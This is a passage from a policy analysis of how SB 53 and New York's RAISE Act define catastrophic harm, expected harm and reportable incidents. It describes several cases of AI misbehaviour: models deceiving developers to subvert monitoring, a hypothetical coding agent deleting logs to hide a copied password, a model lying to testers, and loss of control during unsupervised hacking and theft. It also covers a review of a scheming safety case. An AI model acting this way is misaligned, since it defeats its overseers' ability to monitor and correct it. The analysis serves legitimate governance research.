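An event with 40 critical patients falls below a threshold of more than 50 in both counties, but would probably meet the EU's threshold of one death in both. A capacity test distinguishes the counties only if it requires the event to *exceed* local capacity, because 40 critical patients would arguably *test* capacity in Los Angeles too.

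The answer also depends on whose capacity counts. *A full response chain surge capacity test of a small rural hospital* (Ugelvik, Lennquist Montán and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2024 simulation of a tunnel crash with 60 casualties near a 64-bed hospital in Norway. Seventeen patients were critical on arrival, and the trauma room had space for only three reduced teams at a time. The hospital had too few surgeons for its critical patients, but its intensive care unit coped because helicopters took 13 patients to a trauma center 100 kilometers away, which also sent surgeons and anesthetists. The crash exceeded the hospital's capacity but probably not the region's. A legal definition would have to specify which capacity counts.

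### A $400 million loss

Suppose a model acting without human oversight hacks into a port and a power station and wrecks $400 million of equipment. The damage is well under SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

The Caribbean island of Dominica has about 70,000 people and an economy of roughly $700 million a year, so the $400 million loss would be more than half its annual output. The government could not pay for repairs out of taxes and would need foreign loans or aid. California's economy produces that much in less than an hour. A capacity test would very likely count the attack in Dominica and exclude it in California, unless the power cuts there were severe.

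Ownership and insurance complicate this. If a foreign company owned the equipment and had insured it in London, Dominica's government might pay very little, but the island could still be without reliable power for months. In that case, the blackout would be the reason to call the event a disaster.

### Objections to a threshold that moves

A developer can hardly know how many patients every town could treat. Lennquist Montán and colleagues could not publish the capacities they measured because Swedish security rules classify that information. Many hospitals don't know their own capacity either. In a Norwegian survey, *A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters*, only 34 of 97 respondents said their hospital had an estimate of its capacity, and none of the 12 trauma centers had made one in the previous five years.

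A community's capacity to cope can be roughly estimated. *Assessment of community vulnerability and medical surge capacity* used bed numbers to estimate the most casualties that designated hospitals in each municipality could handle in a major disaster. Gomez and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Gandhi and colleagues on assessing societies' capacity to deal with AI. But even exact figures for every community wouldn't help much with a safety plan, because the developer doesn't know which town an attacker will choose. Legislators could tell developers to plan for harm that would overwhelm a typical small county, but that would amount to a lower fixed threshold. The objection is much weaker for incident reports, because by then it is known where the harm happened and whether officials asked for help.

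The threshold would also depend on public spending. Glenn County's hospital closed because a federal agency measured the road to the next hospital as 32 miles, three short of the minimum for a status that brought higher payments. The hospital argued that ambulances take a different, 35.7-mile route. Under a capacity test, this dispute could have decided whether a later attack on the county counted as a disaster. The hospital has since regained its status, but in February 2026 its former head was still looking for money to build a new hospital, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

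Defenders of the test can rightly reply that the harm got worse when the hospital closed, since the same wound is more likely to kill someone who is 40 minutes from a surgeon. But the developer did nothing differently. It seems acceptable for a hospital closure to create a duty to report, but much less acceptable for it to expose a company to a large fine.

The most serious weakness of a capacity test in a law about dangerous models is that the result depends partly on the victims' hospitals. A model that helped someone injure 40 people in Glenn County is no more dangerous than one that gave the same help in Los Angeles. The law sometimes treats the same conduct differently in different places. It also makes a careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones pay for all the resulting fractures, even if a healthier person would have had only bruises. But that rule affects how much the driver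 owes, not whether the driver was careless.

A capacity-based definition would have a perverse effect in a liability shield like SB 3444. If the bill had protected developers from lawsuits over harm that exceeded a community's capacity to cope, victims in Glenn County could have lost their right to compensation while victims of the same attack in Los Angeles kept theirs.

A well-prepared society would also report fewer disasters. If Los Angeles copes with an attack and nobody has to report it, officials elsewhere may never learn how the model helped the attackers. One solution, based on the OECD's categories, is to require a report for every serious incident and use capacity only to decide what happens next. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar framework, which sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need an "alert" because a country could use support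 or information, and those that need no international response.

### A number or a call for help

Legislators could also combine a fixed number with a capacity test. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* do this by also accepting smaller events that led to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. SB 53 could cover harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people *or* leads the governor to proclaim a state of emergency. This would be easy to add because California's emergency law already uses a capacity test. One ground for a state of emergency is a disaster likely to be beyond the control of any single county or city. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, also coordinates the state's emergency response.

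An emergency declaration can also cover harm that is hard to measure in casualties or property damage. In May 2022, Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after a ransomware gang crippled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems.

Emergency declarations are political decisions, however, and some are precautions. Governor Newsom proclaimed an emergency over bird flu in December 2024, when California had a few dozen human cases, nearly all of them mild. Precautionary declarations would do little harm under SB 53, since a frontier model would still have to do something on the law's list for the event to count. It would be a bigger problem if a governor delayed a declaration to avoid looking unprepared, because the developer might then have no duty to report.

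A formula based on population does not depend on a politician's decision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency uses one when a governor asks for help repairing public property. Its guideline for fiscal year 2025 was $1.89 of damage per resident, which comes to about $75 million for California and $1.1 million for Wyoming.

The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms combine a percentage with a fixed number in one of their thresholds for computer failures, which Gomez and colleagues list as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. A failure at a bank with 5,000 clients meets this threshold if it affects 501 of them, while a failure at a bank with 10 million clients meets it at about 1%.

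A similar rule for casualties might cover events that harm more than 50 people, or more than one in every 1,000 residents of a county, with a minimum of ten people so that a single injury in a tiny county would not count. The threshold would be 29 people in Glenn County and 51 in Los Angeles, so the 40 patients would count only in Glenn. This is probably the most practical version of a capacity test, since anyone can calculate the threshold from census data without needing confidential hospital data. It is also cruder, because Glenn County's threshold would have been the same before its hospital closed.

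### Attacks in many places at once

Suppose attackers use one model to poison people in 30 rural counties on the same day, leaving 40 critically ill in each. The total is 1,200, but no county exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50. The law would count the victims together only if the attacks were "a single incident", which is arguable if one group planned them all and unlikely if the attackers acted separately.

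Each county would need outside help, and all of them would ask the same hospitals. The Norwegian hospital sent 13 patients to one trauma center and borrowed its specialists. If the same crash had happened in three valleys that evening, the center would have received 39 patients and had far fewer staff to lend.

Something like this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Trends in Patient Transfers From Overall and Caseload-Strained US Hospitals* cites a survey of 155 small rural hospitals, in which 92% of respondents said the main barrier to transferring patients was a shortage of beds or hospitals willing to accept them, and 78% said their farthest transfers were more than 100 miles. So simultaneous attacks can exceed a nation's capacity even if it could easily handle any one of them.

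A capacity test can cover this if officials can add events together. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", and *Emergency preparedness, resilience and response guidance for UK hospital transfusion teams* reports that NHS England's definition of a mass-casualty incident also covers a series. The UN calls a disaster small-scale if a local community needs outside help, and large-scale if a society needs national or international help. Thirty small-scale disasters could together become a large-scale one. Gomez and colleagues cite Nguyen (2025), who draws a similar distinction between AI incidents, emergencies and crises, and proposes making preparedness for crises a goal of AI governance.

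Officials would have to recognize the pattern within hours to send help where it was most needed, but at first each county would know only about its own patients. The developer might be the first to connect the attacks, if its logs showed similar requests from all the attackers. But SB 53 gives the developer up to 24 hours to alert the authorities, even when lives are at imminent risk.

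## Probability and expected harm

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act specify how large an attack must be before a developer has to plan for it, but not how likely it must be. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above the severity threshold, and neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's text of RAISE defines that phrase or sets a minimum probability.

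### What "foreseeable and material" might mean

California courts interpret "foreseeable" broadly. In 1983 the state's supreme court heard the case of a man who saw a car coming toward the telephone booth he was in and could not get the door open in time. The chance of a car hitting any particular booth is tiny, but the court let him take his case to a jury. It wrote that foreseeability is "not to be measured by what is more probable than not" and includes anything likely enough that a thoughtful person would take it into account. Developers already test whether their models could help with a biological attack, so they would have trouble arguing that nobody could foresee one.

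"Material" probably excludes more risks, but its meaning is less clear. It could mean only "not trivial", as it seems to in "materially contribute". American securities law offers a more useful meaning. A company has to decide whether an uncertain event, such as a possible merger, is material to its investors, and since 1988 the Supreme Court has told courts to weigh both the event's probability and its size. On that reading, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic could be material even if a 1-in-1,000 chance of 51 injuries were not. This reading doesn't give developers a numerical threshold, but it fits the California legislature's statement that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

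The laws also don't specify a time period, which matters because a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year is about 1 in 100 over a decade. They leave unclear whether the developer should estimate the risk before or after adding safeguards. If the estimate accounts for safeguards, a developer could argue that a well-guarded model poses no catastrophic risk, although the developer's plan would still have to cover capabilities that "could pose" one.

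### Three risks compared

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer finds that its model creates three risks. Each would come from a single incident in which the model did something on the laws' list, and the only people seriously hurt would be those who died.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Above the severity threshold? |
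|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Poisoning at a station | 1 in 2 | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Poisoning on a bus | Certain | 40 | 40 | No |

The threshold of more than 50 can include the pandemic and the station poisonings, but it excludes the bus poisonings, even though their expected toll over ten years is higher than the station's (400 deaths compared with about 300). The pandemic would probably not happen in that time, but its expected toll is 25 times that of the bus poisonings. The law would cover the pandemic only if a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough to be "material", which seems likely when a million lives are at stake.

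Real forecasts are uncertain. An attack that a developer expects to kill 40 people might kill 60. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance of more than 50 victims, the law probably still covers the risk. The threshold clearly excludes a likely attack only if something, such as the number of seats on a bus, limits the number of victims to 50 or fewer.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

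SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but their plans must describe how they define and assess those thresholds. New York has the same requirement, except that the description must be "in detail". A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards.

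A company does not break either law by setting its thresholds too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that California can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a minimum that applies to every company. Even a developer's failure to follow its own framework may be hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, notes that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

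The harm levels behind these thresholds can be far above the legal one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 40 times the number of casualties in SB 53 and 200 times the dollar amount. OpenAI says that a high bar gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

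In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It repeats the phrase "foreseeable and material" and uses the statute's numbers, but its threshold of "greater than 50 fatalities" leaves out serious injuries. OpenAI still uses its older framework, which it notes may define catastrophic risk differently.

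OpenAI's stated harm level fell by a factor of at least 40, from thousands of deaths to 51. The new document's upper tiers for biological and cyber risks still repeat the older framework's capability thresholds for stronger safeguards almost word for word, although planning for fewer deaths might be expected to lower them. This suggests that the number of casualties has little influence on where the company sets its thresholds.

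| Document | Casualties | Money | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, governance framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No figure |
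| Google DeepMind, safety framework, September 2025 | "Severe scale", no number | No figure | "Additional expected harm", no number |
| Anthropic, scaling policy, April 2026 | "Catastrophic", no number | No figure | No figure |

The Google DeepMind and Anthropic wordings are as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, taken at face value, this wording describes help that "many models already" give. The company said it had meant something narrower and would probably revise the text.

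These differences affect what companies do. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that no earlier model had finished. GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber capabilities, so the company added safeguards and a program for vetted users. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its policy's list of risks two months earlier and had no threshold for them. Anthropic still chose to restrict the model to selected organizations.

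None of the three companies gives a probability at which it would act. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives no figures for the probabilities. It sometimes relies instead on whether the evidence rules out a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold. This rule is cautious, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI thought the chance was 2% or 60%.

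The problem is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice when the company loosens it.

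### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

Outside reviewers encountered this problem in reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the argument. In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and wrote that society, not DeepMind, should decide where to draw the line.

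The reviewers needed a definition of severe harm to judge whether the model was incapable of it, so they wrote their own. Drawing on the RAISE Act and a British security scale, they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Legislators had left the working thresholds to developers, DeepMind had left the definition to society, and the reviewers went back to the legislators' numbers.

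DeepMind had assumed that causing severe harm under normal oversight takes great skill at avoiding detection. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything, and because their definition includes a numerical threshold, both can be checked against it. The CrowdStrike outage, which they put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, easily meets the threshold. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, which is less than half the threshold.

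### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues published in July 2026, tries to replace such wording with estimates. For each kind of attack, it calculates:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

It does this once with AI and once without, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up the differences for all kinds of attack.

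For ransomware attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It assumes that if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, there would be 5,000 more attempts a year, 60% of which would succeed, adding $12 billion. The calculation applies the 60% rate only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals also used the model and succeeded at that rate, the added cost would be $32 billion.

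Across ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Only two of the main inputs rest on outside evidence:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion a year | Published estimate, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Its division among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Authors' assumption, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
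| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Authors' assumption |
| Success rate of extra attempts on large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 simulated attacks |
| Success rate of other extra attempts | 0.1% to 30% | Authors' assumption |
| Effect of restricting access | From double the harm to almost none | Authors' assumption |
| AI's help to defenders | None | Authors' assumption |

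Even the 60% figure assumes that results from a simulated network apply to a real company. A second method in the paper, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

The total also depends little on how good the model is at hacking. A model at the level of GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, would add $55.9 billion. A model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes that don't require hacking skill.

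Access to the model affects the estimate far more. If the developer published the model's weights, the estimate would double to $135.8 billion. Safety filters would instead reduce it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. These differences follow directly from the assumed effects of restricting access, so they show how effective safeguards would need to be, without measuring any existing safeguard.

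Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with SB 53's $1 billion threshold. To bring the harm below that threshold, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. They note that the comparison is loose, because their figure is a yearly total for the whole world and SB 53's is for property damage in a single incident. On their assumptions, a model that increased phishing attempts by just over 1% would add $1 billion of harm a year, spread across separate losses of about $10,000 each.

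The inputs behind the estimate of $67.9 billion in expected annual harm also allow a rough estimate of the risk of a single $1 billion disaster, which is closer to the statute's test. Only two of the ten kinds of attack, those on critical infrastructure and those on whole nations, cost more than $1 billion per success on average. Public access to the model would add about one successful attack of these kinds every 380 years, which accounts for roughly $10 million of the $67.9 billion. The inputs for these attacks are guesses, but they show that a model can far exceed $1 billion in expected annual harm while adding very little risk of a single $1 billion disaster.

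The paper's firmest conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, holds up fairly well. The total is $13.6 billion with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, and about $18 billion if AI defenses cancel out all the extra common crime. It falls below $1 billion, to around $550 million, only if both assumptions hold and the success rate is 8.4%.

The paper bases its proposed threshold on the simulated attack rather than the dollar total. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the attack at a rate reliably above zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. Outsiders can check that rate much more easily than an estimate of worldwide crime.

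### Why biology got no number

In principle, the same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues had no data to use in it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the harm from a success is hypothetical. Researchers therefore can't check their estimates for bioterrorism against years of records, as they can for ransomware.

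An attacker would have to complete several stages, including planning, obtaining the pathogen, preparing it and releasing it. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI models already help a great deal with planning, but the later stages depend more on materials and laboratory skill. The paper treats this as some reassurance, but warns that automated laboratories and other tools are making those stages easier, and that an attacker who fails by one route may try another.

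A small increase in an attack's chance of success can mean a large increase in expected harm. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack well and a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing all the remaining steps. Perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance of success only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. But if a successful attack would kill a million people, expected deaths per attempt would rise from 50 to 100.

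Existing tests cannot provide the missing numbers. Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's written plans for making a weapon. The plans improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and the published figures have no margins of error, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. The paper found no test that covers a whole attack, that several companies have validated, and that still leaves room for better models to score higher.

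For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of an estimate of harm. A model would cross it if progress ran at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

### Expected harm as a legal test

Ranking the three invented risks by expected harm gives a more sensible order than a severity threshold does, with the pandemic first, the bus second and the station third. Courts are also familiar with the idea. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

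The pandemic's probability of 1 in 1,000 is hard to estimate. One expert might say 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and no past events could show which was wrong. The expected toll would then be between one and 10,000 deaths a year, so the pandemic could be by far the worst of the three risks or the least. A few huge events can account for most of the deaths, so estimates of their probability matter most, but those estimates also have the least evidence behind them.

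The developer would usually make the first estimate, and it has a reason to make it low. Both states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an estimate of "1 in a million" would probably be exempt. Critics could abuse the test in the other direction by imagining a disaster large enough to bring a model under the law, since a 1-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths also comes to 1,000 expected deaths.

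Regulators of factories and chemical plants take a middle approach by attaching a probability to each level of harm. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition uses almost the same casualty figure but gives no probability. The pandemic and the station would both exceed the British limit, while a 1-in-100,000 chance of 60 deaths would not.

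The British limit would still not cover the bus, but a sliding scale could. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allowed a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing ten people and a 1-in-10-million chance of killing 100. With limits like these, an official needs to know only whether a risk exceeds the limit, which is easier than estimating its exact probability. Judging this is still much harder for AI than for a chemical plant, where engineers have decades of data on leaking valves.

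For now, estimates of expected harm seem too uncertain to justify a fine or a suspension, since a developer could always find an expert with a lower estimate. Expected harm has no role in incident reports, because after an attack officials can count the victims and the remaining dispute is over what caused it. It is most useful in safety plans, where a rough ranking of risks is better than none. Raman and colleagues recommend mapping the likelihood of each outcome against its severity and accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds.

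Legislators could require developers to publish a range for the probability and severity of each risk in their plans and explain their reasoning, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI already estimates both for three of its four risk categories, so this would take little extra work. An auditor could then ask why a company's estimate for a biological attack had fallen since the previous year even though its models had become more capable.

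## Near misses and harm that accumulates

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Near misses are some of the best evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because they happen much more often. If thieves copied the weights of three frontier models in one year, officials would have good reason to think an AI-assisted attack had become more likely, even if nobody had used the copies yet. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developers would not have to report any of the thefts.

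### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The two laws use the same list to define a critical safety incident (AGORA's copy of SB 53; New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered more, according to a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Event | July 2025 draft of SB 53 | SB 53 as enacted and amended RAISE |
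|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Only if harm results | Only if harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death, bodily injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

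The committee's analysis for the September hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this narrowing among the changes made to address opponents' concerns and describes the remaining categories as "those that actually result in harm".

The change matters most for stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model in March, and in November someone uses the copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The developer doesn't have to report anything in March, when a report would be most useful to the police. It has to report in November only if it learns that its model was involved, and it may never find out, because it has no logs from a model running on someone else's computers.

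The laws' 24-hour rule for emergencies does not fill this gap. It applies only when an event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident and could soon kill or badly hurt someone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have read the rule more broadly. It gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of something a developer must tell the police. Under the enacted text, that detection is probably not a critical safety incident until the weapon hurts someone. A court could treat the committee's analysis as evidence of what legislators intended, but the wording of the definition would favor the developer.

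Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report when nobody has been hurt. It counts only if the model deceives the developer, so a model running on a bank's own servers that faked records to fool the bank would not qualify. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the laws don't specify what to compare the risk with. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log to hide that it copied a password. The risk may well be higher than the developer believed the day before, but it is no higher than with the previous model if that model was just as deceptive.

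Deception in a test can count if engineers designed the test to elicit some other behavior. For example, a model being tested on how well it finds software flaws might lie to the engineers about which computers it entered.

New York's legislators gave up even more than California's. In the version of RAISE they passed in June 2025, a "safety incident" could be an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The National Law Review lists the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a frontier model among the events this definition covered. The 2026 amendments replaced the definition with California's list. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), is still shorter than California's,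 but developers now have fewer kinds of event to report.

### When a catastrophic risk materializes

"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" can be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose the railway poisoner mixed his gas badly, and a release that could have killed hundreds of people seriously injured 12. On the narrow reading, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties, so it materializes only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured. On the broad reading, the risk materializes when someone carries out the attack, however much harm results.

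The text partly supports the broad reading. The phrase "harm resulting from" includes no number, and the narrow reading makes it nearly redundant, because the materialization would already be the harm. The narrow reading also leads to the odd result described earlier, where one injury from an escaped model is reportable but 50 from a poisoning are not.

Even so, the narrow reading is probably more natural. If a fire only scorches the kitchen, the homeowner's risk of losing the house has not materialized. Legislators also set a threshold of one injury for stolen weights and loss of control, so they could have done the same here. A cautious developer would report the 12 injuries anyway, because a needless report has little downside and failing to file a required one can bring a large developer a penalty of up to $1 million.

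If the police catch the poisoner with a working canister at the station entrance, neither reading requires a report. Yet the developer's logs might show how he got past its safeguards, and other developers could use that information to block the same method before someone else tries it.

### A test of ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which incidents reporting criteria miss. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and older systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight. An official would apply them in order:

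1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the official escalates the incident immediately, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
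5. Has a recognized type of harm occurred, and does it score at least 4 out of 5 for severity?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was the incident a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

They then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
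| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
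| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of websites plants propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework, not SB 53 or the EU AI Act, so the results don't measure how often those laws miss an incident. They also chose the incidents themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might classify them differently.

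Two of the escalations are hard to reconcile with the framework's rules. The fake images and the psychological harm each scored no higher than 3 for severity in any one category, and the framework has no way of combining categories. The paper reports this but still describes both as passing the severity test once the cases were grouped.

Of the incidents, the ricin plot most resembles the attacks that SB 53 is meant to address, but the framework excluded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the suspect already knew some toxicology. The evidence may justify that result, but the order of the criteria is a problem. An official has to establish that AI was a cause before reaching the rule for immediate escalation, and this could take too long in an emergency.

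The paper's criticisms of existing laws come mainly from comparing their wording with what the incidents would have required. It identifies four patterns that lead laws to miss incidents:

- They require confirmed harm, even when a developer can see only the event that might lead to it.
- They assess incidents individually, so they miss harm that adds up.
- They use legal tests that developers can't easily check against their own data, such as whether someone has infringed fundamental rights.
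- They look for events with a beginning and an end, although some harm is continuous.

The psychological harm is an example of the last pattern. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed the risk factors in the table. This incident didn't happen on any one date. Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level. A developer might, for instance, have to file a report if the share rose from 0.07% to 0.1%. For now, each company would choose its own baseline, because companies don't measure the same things.

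Leaving continuous psychological harm out of a law about catastrophes is defensible, since other laws can deal with it. SB 53's more serious problems are that it requires confirmed harm and does not add incidents together, which can hide preparations for a large attack or the full size of one.

The paper describes SB 53 inaccurately in two places. It says the theft of model weights is reportable if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but property damage appears only in the law's whistleblower protections, not in its duty to report. The paper also presents deception as a trigger that needs no confirmed harm, but omits the condition that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The enacted law is therefore narrower than the paper suggests, which strengthens the criticism that the law doesn't require reports until harm has occurred.

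### Ten thousand thefts of $200,000

Suppose a model acting without human oversight breaks into the bank accounts of 10,000 small companies and steals $200,000 from each. The total is $2 billion, twice SB 53's property threshold, and unsupervised theft is among the kinds of conduct the law covers. But SB 53 requires the harm to arise from "a single incident". If a court counts each theft as a separate incident, none is large enough to meet the threshold. The thefts would also fall outside the other three kinds of critical safety incident, unless someone was physically hurt or the model deceived its developer.

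The July draft would almost certainly have covered the thefts as one "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators deleted those words, and courts often infer that a deletion was meant to change the law. This inference is the best argument against adding the thefts together, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a single incident, and might look for a common time, plan or cause.

| How the thefts happen | Same time | Same plan | Same cause |
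|---|---|---|---|
| A model robs every company in one night, on one instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model works through the list over six months | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 criminals separately use the model to exploit one flaw in banking software | No | No | Yes |
| 10,000 criminals separately use the model to exploit different flaws | No | No | Only if the model's hacking ability is the cause |

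The thefts in one night are probably a single incident, and the six-month campaign might be. The other two almost certainly are not.

SB 53 does not define "incident", and a similar gap in some insurance policies led to a dispute over billions of dollars after the September 11 attacks. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of insurance for each "occurrence", and argued that two planes hitting two towers were two occurrences. Insurers whose policies defined "occurrence" to include a series of similar causes had to pay for only one. A jury found that there were two under the policies of nine other insurers, which did not define the word.

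Sidhu and colleagues list several open problems in AI incident reporting, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments.

### Adding up incidents with the same cause

Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, requires those firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Under its detailed rules, two or more small failures within six months count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause and together meet the criteria for a major one.

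A similar rule in SB 53 would probably cover the thefts in one night, most or all of the six-month campaign, and the 10,000 criminals who exploited the same flaw within six months. Whether it covered the criminals who exploited different flaws would depend on what counts as a cause. Gomez and colleagues would let officials group incidents by a shared technical fault, model capability or context. Grouping by capability could be too broad, so a shared flaw or plan is a better test. If "the model is good at hacking" counted as a root cause, every crime that anyone committed with the model's help would belong to one incident, and a popular model would eventually pass $1 billion.

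A developer also can't count thefts committed with other companies' models. If the thieves divided the work equally among five companies' models, each developer could find at most 2,000 thefts worth $400 million. Only someone with all five companies' data could discover that the total was $2 billion. A state office could add up the losses, but only if developers reported thefts that fall below the threshold.

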